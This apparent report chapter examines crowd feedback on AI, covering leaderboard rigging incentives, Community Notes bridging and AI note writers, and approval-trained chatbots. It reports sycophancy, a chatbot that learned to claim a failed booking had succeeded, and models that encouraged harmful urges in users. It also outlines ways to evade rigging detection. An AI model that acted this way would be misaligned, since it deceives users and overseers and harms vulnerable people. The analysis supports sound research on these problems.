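Developers are no longer the only people with money at stake. On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay a dollar if a particular company or model is first on Arena's text ranking at a set time. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives monthly volumes that it collected from the two markets' own data feeds:

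| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What traders bet on | A company | A named model |
| Check on 31 December 2026 (US Eastern time) | Noon | 10 a.m. |
| Total volume, August 2025 to October 2026 | $202 million | $11.8 million |
| Busiest month | $36.3 million (December 2025) | $3.2 million (February 2026) |
| October 2026 | $4.2 million | $97,000 |

These totals may greatly overstate how much money people risked. For January 2026, Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* lists $7.5 million in trades on Meituan, a Chinese company that did not win. Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January* lists $258,000 for the same contract. The larger figure may count every contract bought as a full dollar, even if the buyer paid only a few cents.

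A developer wants a model to stay near the top, but a bettor needs the manipulation to last only until the contract expires. Under *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's terms for one contract, later changes to the ranking don't count, so the bettor would still win if Arena found and removed rigged votes a day after expiry. Kalshi also has terms for a contract that pays if a developer has the top model on any single day before a set date, which gives an attacker many chances. Both contracts use the ranking without style control, so an attractive style can also decide who gets paid.

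If two models have the same rank, both markets choose the one with the higher score, however small the difference, so a slight change in scores can still decide these contracts. Polymarket uses alphabetical order if even the unrounded scores are equal. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led its Gemini 4 Argon by 11 points. Swapping their order would have changed which Kalshi contract was winning, but Google would have won on Polymarket either way.

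Suppose someone buys 20,000 contracts on the second-placed model at 20 cents each, for $4,000. If the model finishes first, they make a $16,000 profit. If a thousand rigged votes guaranteed that result, the scheme would be profitable as long as each vote cost less than $16. The size of the market limits such schemes, because large purchases push up the price and someone has to take the other side. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* lists only 89 traders and a volume of $10,000 for that Polymarket question, too little for a trade this large.

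Nobody appears to have shown that a bettor rigged votes on Arena. The successful traders described in Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* made money by following the news and the leaderboard closely. One earned $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025 after noticing that others had misread the ranking when OpenAI released GPT-5.

On other questions, traders have already bet on outcomes they controlled or knew in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) describes a former congressman who bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address, and a soldier who bet on a military operation. The equivalent on Arena would be an employee who bets knowing that a strong model is about to appear, or a trader who also votes on Arena. Either would be hard to trace on Polymarket's overseas platform,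 where people can trade anonymously with cryptocurrency.

### Defences and who pays for them

Many of Arena's defences make it harder for one person to cast many votes. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues began working with its developers, the site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. The developers were also adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. These measures hinder Sybil attacks, but they also take up honest voters' time and reduce their anonymity. Arena relies on unpaid visitors, and some will stop voting if it asks too much of them.

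Daily limits on battles per account work best against attacks that need many battles. If the limit were 50, an attack that needed 20,000 battles would take 400 accounts one day. An attack that needed 500 would take ten accounts one day, or one account ten days.

Arena could also look for voters whose choices always help the same model. An honest voter's choices should help any given model about as often as they harm it, so 20 helpful votes in a row would happen by chance about once in a million. But if a million people each cast 20 votes and Arena checked each person against 300 models, it would get almost 300 false alarms. An attacker could avoid notice by helping the target in only 15 votes out of 20, as about 2 per cent of honest voters would by chance. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that rigging is hard to detect if a group shares the work or each person rigs only some votes. They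 also suggest stopping people from viewing many battles without voting, since attackers do this while waiting for their target to appear. But honest users who can't tell which answer is better would then have to guess or leave.

Individual checks don't work against strategic prompting, because every vote is sincere. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian prompts would count no more than the usual few. However, a few votes in a small group could then have a large effect on the ranking. Attackers could also choose a category that the operators hadn't thought of. When the researchers divided prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics instead of language, models still rose by up to 14 places.

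One countermeasure tested against strategic nomination is to aggregate votes with a harmonic Borda count. A voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third, and so on, so differences among low-ranked models matter less. Both the standard and harmonic counts are used in real elections. Candidates and voters in Kiribati have exploited the standard count, while the same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic one. When adapted to Arena data, the harmonic rule cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. It also changes the order of models when nobody is cheating, so some honest developers would lose places.

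A rule against submitting many similar models at once would be simpler, and so would the limits on private testing that Singh and colleagues want. Both would burden developers, who would lose useful feedback or have to publish the scores of failed prototypes. They would probably burden Arena too, because it sells evaluations to the companies whose submissions it would restrict.

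## Community Notes: human raters decide which AI-written notes are shown

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users of the social network X write short notes that correct misleading posts or add missing context. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm uses their ratings to choose which ones the public sees. Since September 2025, AI programs have also written notes, but only people may rate them. These human ratings help decide whether the public sees a particular AI-written note, whereas votes on Chatbot Arena rank whole models.

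*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors need a verified phone number, at least six months on X and a clean record under its rules. These volunteers start by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Each contributor has a "rating impact" score, which rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. Contributors can write their own notes once their score reaches 5.

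This score gives people a reason to rate carefully, but it rewards them for predicting the verdict on a note. A newcomer who thinks a note is accurate but expects others to reject it does better by rating it unhelpful or not rating it.

### The bridging formula

An ordinary majority vote lets the larger political side decide. Community Notes instead uses bridging, an aggregation rule that rewards approval from raters who usually disagree with one another. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

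predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the overall mean, i(u) is the leniency of rater u and i(n) is the helpfulness of note n. The last two terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when they have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

The algorithm has no data on anyone's politics. It finds the values that bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings, with a penalty that keeps values near zero unless there are enough ratings to support larger ones. People who rate the same notes in the same way get similar viewpoint values, and in practice the scale runs roughly from left to right. If one side rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the viewpoint term can account for the difference. Only approval that viewpoints and leniency can't explain counts as helpfulness.

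*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule that a note must have a helpfulness score above 0.4 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 to be shown. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), the system now also uses models for particular topics and groups, a required surplus of helpful ratings, and filters based on raters' records and the reasons they tick. The limit on viewpoint still applies. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

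Suppose right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of 1 and left-leaning raters −1, everyone is equally lenient, and the overall mean is 0.2. If we ignore the penalty, the formula predicts an average rating of 0.2 + i(n) + f(n) on the right and 0.2 + i(n) − f(n) on the left. The note's helpfulness, i(n), is therefore the midpoint of these two averages, minus 0.2. Its viewpoint, f(n), is half the amount by which the right's average exceeds the left's.

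| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the right | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Helpful ratings from the left | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| All helpful ratings | 78 of 100 (78%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Viewpoint, f(n) | 0.425 | 0.04 |
| Helpfulness, i(n) | 0.325 | 0.48 |
| Shown to the public | No | Yes |

Note A has more than twice as many approvals as note B and a higher approval rate, but X shows note B. If another 800 right-leaning people rated note A and 95 per cent of them liked it, its overall approval would rise to 93 per cent, but its helpfulness score would stay at 0.325. The Tesla tracker's headline figure similarly changes whenever the mix of drivers changes. Bridging removes this problem, but only for the one difference between raters that it measures.

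### After the end of majority rule

X introduced bridging on 28 February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Contributors' estimated viewpoints formed two separate peaks in both periods, but the peaks were less distinct after the change. They also became less distinct among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers were not the only cause.

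Bertani and colleagues also mapped who rated whose notes well or badly. Alignment, a measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups, fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Antagonism, the share of interactions that were negative, rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Contributors therefore disagreed more often, but less predictably along political lines. The researchers suggest the rating impact score as one explanation, because contributors can earn it more easily by finding one obvious flaw than by checking that a note's sources support its claims.

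The evidence that the notes improved is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 of them, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but in a sample of that size the difference could be due to chance. Bertani and colleagues don't claim that bridging caused any of these changes, since the programme was growing at the same time. However, a banner told contributors about the new rule, so it is plausible that some changed how they rated.

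### How AI programs earn the right to write

Researchers at several universities and on X's Community Notes team proposed opening the programme to AI. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued that people trust a note because of who evaluates it, not who drafts it. If so, AI could supply more notes, faster, without making the programme less legitimate. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Raters see a label on AI-generated notes.

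Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain how the system works. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so theirs is an insider's account. Anyone can run an AI writer, but it must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, for example that at least 95 per cent of them have working links. After that, the number of notes it may submit each day depends mainly on its recent hit rate:

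hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

The count leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500. For example, a writer with 200 notes reaches the higher limit if raters find 44 of them helpful and four unhelpful. This is one of the few deployed systems in which a crowd's pooled judgement directly determines how much an AI program may do.

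The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which is based on the Grok models. One component picks posts that are likely to get a successful note, others draft notes, and several more reject weak drafts. In June 2026, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest source feed, submitted notes on 8,981 of them and had notes shown on 946. It also checks ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. If its confidence is high enough, it can delete a note after only three or four ratings.

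These components save volunteers a lot of work but complicate the claim that people are in charge. Although human ratings still determine which notes X shows, models trained to predict those ratings choose which of the Community Writer's notes people can rate and how long each note has to gain support. A note that a few early raters judge poorly may disappear before anyone with opposing views has seen it.

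### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one model to search for evidence and another to write the notes. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The raw results were mixed:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
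|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful and shown | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| No verdict | 85.81% | 77.85% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

Raters approved AI notes less often than human notes, but also rejected them less often. Much of this could be due to timing. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the penalty in the formula keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

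To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then recalculated the scores. This left 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The AI notes had an average helpfulness of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. A larger share of the AI notes would have been shown (2.40 per cent against 1.89), but this difference could have been due to chance. Both shares were low because the filtering had removed most of each note's ratings.

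Another comparison used people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They gave the two notes the same rating 71 per cent of the time. When the ratings differed, they favoured the AI note in 54.4 per cent of cases, which would be a modest lead of about 30 points on Chatbot Arena's scale.

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes got better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum. In their model, the advantage on the scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The smaller figure matters more because Community Notes requires agreement from both sides. Their AI writer often cited Reuters, the BBC and other established news organisations, while human writers most often linked to posts on X. People who distrust those organisations may have been less impressed by the AI notes.

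In the reasons they ticked, raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58.2 per cent against 51.2) and less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased. They were also more likely to say that an AI note was not needed (36.6 per cent against 25.7), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often. Li and Bakker did not check the notes' accuracy themselves, so their results measure raters' approval and not how often the AI was right.

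Miller and colleagues report a much larger effect on the number of notes. The daily number of notes shown on X, human and AI combined, grew by 86.0 per cent between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown, while using 22 per cent of all ratings.

The 86.0 per cent figure comes from comparing two dates without a control group, so part of the growth might have happened anyway. AI notes may also have replaced some human ones. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues think that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. People may also have become less willing to write notes when a program is likely to write one first, one of the risks Li, De and colleagues had warned about.

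### Raters who suppress notes

A note needs support from both sides, so either side can block it. If opponents of note B recruited eight people whose past ratings place them on the right to rate it "not helpful", its approval on that side would fall to 18 out of 33 and its helpfulness from 0.48 to 0.39, just under the threshold. Getting note A shown is harder to organise, because extra approval from the right doesn't help. Its supporters would need only five more "helpful" ratings from the left, but those would have to come from people who usually rate like left-leaning users, or from accounts used for months to imitate them. The phone and account-age requirements make a Sybil attack harder, but they don't stop real people from rating dishonestly.

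Truong and colleagues simulated such campaigns by running X's published code on invented ratings. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as they are on X. The researchers knew how helpful each note was, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. With realistically sparse ratings, it failed to publish around 40 per cent or more in most conditions, even though every rater was honest.

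The researchers then added raters who called helpful notes unhelpful:

| Dishonest raters | Share of all raters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone and vote down every helpful note | About 12% | X's algorithm publishes no helpful notes |
| Vote down helpful notes from one side only | About 20% | It publishes none of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's are unaffected |
| Do the same in a crowd that is already polarised or prefers to rate one side's notes | As few as 5% | It fails to publish at least 90% of the targeted notes |

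To try to prevent this, X ignores people unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the verdicts that notes eventually get. In the simulations, this filter removed most dishonest raters while they were rare, but stopped working when they made up about 12 per cent of raters. By then they could decide the verdicts, so the filter counted dishonest ratings as correct and honest ones as mistakes.

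Selective raters can also stay above the limit even when their attacks fail. Suppose someone rates 80 notes honestly, agreeing with the verdict 90 per cent of the time, and votes down 20 others. If all 20 attacks fail, 72 per cent of the person's ratings still match the verdict. Rules that weight raters by their accuracy have the same weakness.

These percentages are shares of the whole pool of raters. About 1.07 million people had rated enough notes to be in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, so 5 per cent would be over 50,000. A campaign against one note needs far fewer people, as the example of note B shows. The simulations covered only the core model and the filter. X's full system has further checks, so the exact thresholds may not apply to it.

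People have organised real campaigns to sway ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes how the account Shadow of Ezra asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about 24, though the timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible. Researchers found at least 20 other similar appeals by this channel or another one.

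Truong and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, which would be easy to notice. But detecting such a fall requires knowing which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's own estimates became less accurate during an attack. They therefore recommend an outside check on notes' viewpoints.

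### Agreement and accuracy

The main objection to bridging is that it measures agreement, and people who disagree about politics can still agree on something false. In the earlier example, a false note that 70 per cent of each side found helpful would score 0.50 and appear under the post. An accurate note with 95 per cent approval on the left and 20 per cent on the right would score 0.375 and would not be shown publicly.

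Community Notes have mostly been accurate where researchers have checked. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97 per cent of the examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and Mohammadi and colleagues report substantial agreement between contributors and professional fact-checkers. This is good evidence about notes written by people, but weaker evidence about AI notes, because developers can train a program to win raters' approval.

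Li, De and colleagues proposed that kind of training. A model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the helpfulness score calculated from those predictions would be the reward. The researchers also warned that if ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, a program trained this way may learn to write notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and false. X has since trained a version of Grok on what people previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues report how often its notes succeed with raters, but not how often they are true.

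Raters who use an AI to check a note may also repeat the AI's mistakes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6 per cent of human notes cited Grok as a source. If Grok writes a note and raters ask Grok whether it is correct, approval from raters on both sides may add very little evidence that it is. Li, De and colleagues propose instead that one AI program argue against a note and another defend it, with the rater judging the argument. That could expose an invented source, unless both programs make the same mistake.

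*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) provides some evidence against a worry among critics that bridging favours vague notes because nobody objects to them. It examined statements from four discussions on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's opinions. It scored each statement by its approval in whichever of two opposing groups liked it less, and found no stable tendency for vaguer statements to score higher. But people wrote those statements to express their views, and rewarding a program for every approval creates a much stronger incentive for wording that offends no one.

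### The cost of saying nothing

Bridging makes false notes less likely, but it also leaves many posts without a note. Only 8.3 per cent of the notes people submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average of 26 hours, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the number remaining kept halving every six hours, about 5 per cent would be left after 26. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which notes reduced reposts by 46 per cent from the time they appeared. At that rate, a note would prevent about 23 per cent of all reposts if it appeared after six hours, but only about 2 per cent if it appeared after 26.

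Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74 per cent of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the ratings company NewsGuard looked at 189 posts containing false claims about the midterm elections and found notes on 13 of them. That figure doesn't show how often bridging kept a note from being shown, because some of the other 176 posts may never have had an accurate note for people to rate.

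AI writers can help supply notes. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time. Raters still have to agree before a note is shown. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* found that writing an accurate, neutrally worded note did not guarantee that it would be published.

Smaller languages may have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76 per cent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85 per cent of all notes. When they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 per cent. The bridging rule did not put Greek notes at a disadvantage once people had rated them, so the remedy there is more Greek-speaking raters. More raters may not help on bitterly divisive subjects, because the new raters may be just as divided.

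### When errors do not follow politics

People could use the same formula to rate a chatbot's answers. Whether it would help depends on how their mistakes are distributed. Suppose an answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, and 81 of 90 ordinary users find it helpful, but only one of ten lawyers does. If the algorithm has learned to place lawyers and other users at opposite ends of its scale, the ten lawyers count for as much as the 90 other users. The answer's helpfulness is then the midpoint of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5, minus the mean of 0.2. That gives 0.30, and the crowd rejects the answer.

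If the scale runs from left to right instead, and both groups are spread evenly along it, the viewpoint term is zero. The answer's helpfulness is then its overall approval of 0.82 minus 0.2, or 0.62, and it passes easily. Bridging is no better than a plain average when the people who notice an error and the people who miss it have the same estimated viewpoint.

With a single scale, the formula captures whatever divides raters most, which on X is politics. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the formula with two scales to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division that was largely independent of left and right. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and major news outlets. Adding the second scale improved predictions of ratings not used in the fitting, while a third scale added little.

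The second division among raters is closely related to which notes X publishes. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left and right, X published 71.5 per cent of those that were also neutral on the second scale, but 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. Using two scales wouldn't by itself get the unpublished notes published, because their estimated helpfulness is low with one scale or two, and some of them may deserve that low estimate. But the second scale does show that one group of raters found them helpful.

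For AI systems, the useful division might be between people who checked an answer and people who didn't, or between specialists and everyone else. The division would have to be stable enough for the algorithm to learn it from past ratings. A lawyer who spots invented court cases may be no better than anyone else at spotting a wrong drug dose, so a scale learned from legal answers could be useless for medical ones. Separate scales for each subject would fix this, but each would need many raters.

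The ratings also have to overlap. Andreou and Sirivianos included only notes with at least five ratings and people who had rated at least ten notes. Many people can rate the same note on X because notes are public, but most chatbot conversations are private, and often only one person sees an answer. A developer could show selected answers to a panel of raters if the users agreed, but the panel would lack much of what the original user knew about the question.

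The effect of bridging also depends on what the crowd is deciding. If a hospital adopts an AI tool only when every major group of users approves, bridging is a cautious rule, because any group that the tool fails can block it. If the hospital uses the same rule to decide which warnings about the tool to publish, the rule is less cautious, because any group can block a warning. When a fault affects only Spanish-speaking patients, other users may see no problem and rate the warning unhelpful, so the people with the best evidence could not get it published.

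## User feedback to developers: ChatGPT and Claude in 2025

Most chatbots let users give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These ratings go privately to the developer, who can use them to monitor the system, train it, or both, whereas ratings on Community Notes determine what the public sees. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The company had trained it partly on their approval. That August and September, Claude users complained of worse answers, and its developer, Anthropic, eventually found faults that its own tests had missed. Both accounts come from the companies, and neither published the underlying feedback.

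### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

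OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update included several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong). The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much weight the clicks had.

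Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares users of a new version with users of the old one. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Most of the company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

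OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so similar feedback helped both train and approve the update. If a company trains a model to win approval and approval rises, that is good evidence the training worked but weak evidence the answers improved. Expert testers were far fewer than users, but their doubts were more useful because they judged the model differently.

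### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose people ask a chatbot yes-or-no questions on which they already have a view, and their view is right 70 per cent of the time. Candid answers are right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the user thinks. Agreeable answers repeat the user's view, so they are right 70 per cent of the time. Users approve of 85 per cent of answers that match their view and 45 per cent of those that don't.

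| | Candid style | Agreeable style |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Answers that match the user's view | 66% | 100% |
| Approval of all answers | 71% | 85% |
| Approval of correct answers | 73% | 85% |
| Approval of incorrect answers | 57% | 85% |

If training on approval raises the share of agreeable answers from 10 to 90 per cent, approval rises from 73 to 84 per cent and accuracy falls from 88 to 72 per cent. The people in the example can't tell which answers are wrong, though none of them prefers a wrong answer to one they know is right.

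The last two rows show that training on users' clicks has also, less obviously, removed some information the clicks contained about accuracy. Users approve of correct answers more often than incorrect ones when the style is candid, but equally often when it is agreeable.

A second reward can prevent this if it has enough weight. When the total reward is a weighted average of accuracy and approval, the candid style scores higher if accuracy has more than about 40 per cent of the weight; otherwise the agreeable style does. A modest change in the weights can therefore change which style the model learns, which fits OpenAI's explanation that several harmless-looking changes had together made the model too agreeable.

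### Training on approval in practice

Meta tested this kind of training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of its chatbot to win "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to an answer. A separate model predicted how likely each answer was to get one, and the researchers used that prediction as a reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety, trying different weights for it.

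| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The paper's summary says the gain in reactions is compatible with "maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. That score came from a model trained on expert raters' preferences, so it isn't a direct measure of accuracy either.

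Before either of these cases became public, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval could produce behaviour worse than flattery. They trained small open models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

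In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use or violence. When only 2 per cent of users were easily influenced and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful behaviour but gave the rest appropriate advice. An average over all users would barely change, and someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none from a targeted user.

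The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When another model filtered out problematic conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. The researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so the experiments show that such targeting can develop but not how common it would be among real users.

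Later evidence from real users is similar but less dramatic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The most common severe type of risk appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers measured the potential for harm and mostly could not see whether any harm followed.

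Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the version told to put accuracy first gave the right final answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent for a very sycophantic one. In policy discussions with 200 people, the accuracy-first version got an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, and the one without special instructions got 4.26. Extra flattery did not raise the ratings further. However, the policy questions had no right answers, and people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its independence.

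Removing approval from training would not remove sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that sycophancy in three open model families arose mainly in pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences played a secondary role. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models with only pre-training rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every later version they tested showed this behaviour. The findings are compatible because supervised fine-tuning comes after pre-training. Feedback can still make existing sycophancy worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how flaws in human judgements can bias a reward towards agreement, and finds that this bias predicts which way a model's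 behaviour will shift.

### Faults that Claude's users noticed

In early August 2025 some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 4 to 18 September |
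| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25–26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 to 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

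The reports were informative because they came from people using the live system for their own work. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users could also describe what had changed, and a report of a Thai word in an English answer is a much better clue than another thumbs down. User reports also helped Anthropic recognise that the word-selection fault might affect an older model, Opus 3.

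The complaints were hard to act on because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, that it had found the causes and taken steps against each.

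The early reports were easy to miss. Suppose Anthropic received 100,000 requests a day, and 1 per cent of normal requests and 10 per cent of misrouted ones led to a complaint. Without a fault, it would get 1,000 complaints a day. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, it would get 1,072, a rise too small to notice if complaints usually varied by 10 per cent from day to day. With 16 per cent misrouted, it would get 2,440. But if engineers had sorted the complaints by server from the start, they would have found 80 from the 800 misrouted requests instead of the usual eight.

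### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026. Its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the model's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it told the model to write shorter answers, which made its code worse. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

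Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use of the tool did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated internal experiments made the deletion bug harder to find, and the instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3 per cent drop on one test only after they ran a broader set. Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

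Two of the three changes were deliberate, so some complaints were about a choice rather than a malfunction. Anthropic had judged that much faster answers were worth slightly less intelligence, and many users disagreed. Responding slowly to complaints can also drive users away. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's replies to their complaints. People who leave stop sending feedback, so a developer who ignores complaints may later receive fewer because users have left, not because the product has improved.

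### Telling a decline from a wave of complaints

Publicity can also increase complaints. If 1 per cent of dissatisfied users normally complain and a popular post raises this to 2 per cent, complaints double even though the answers are no worse. But the post should raise complaints about all servers and versions by a similar proportion, whereas a fault in one server or version raises them mainly there.

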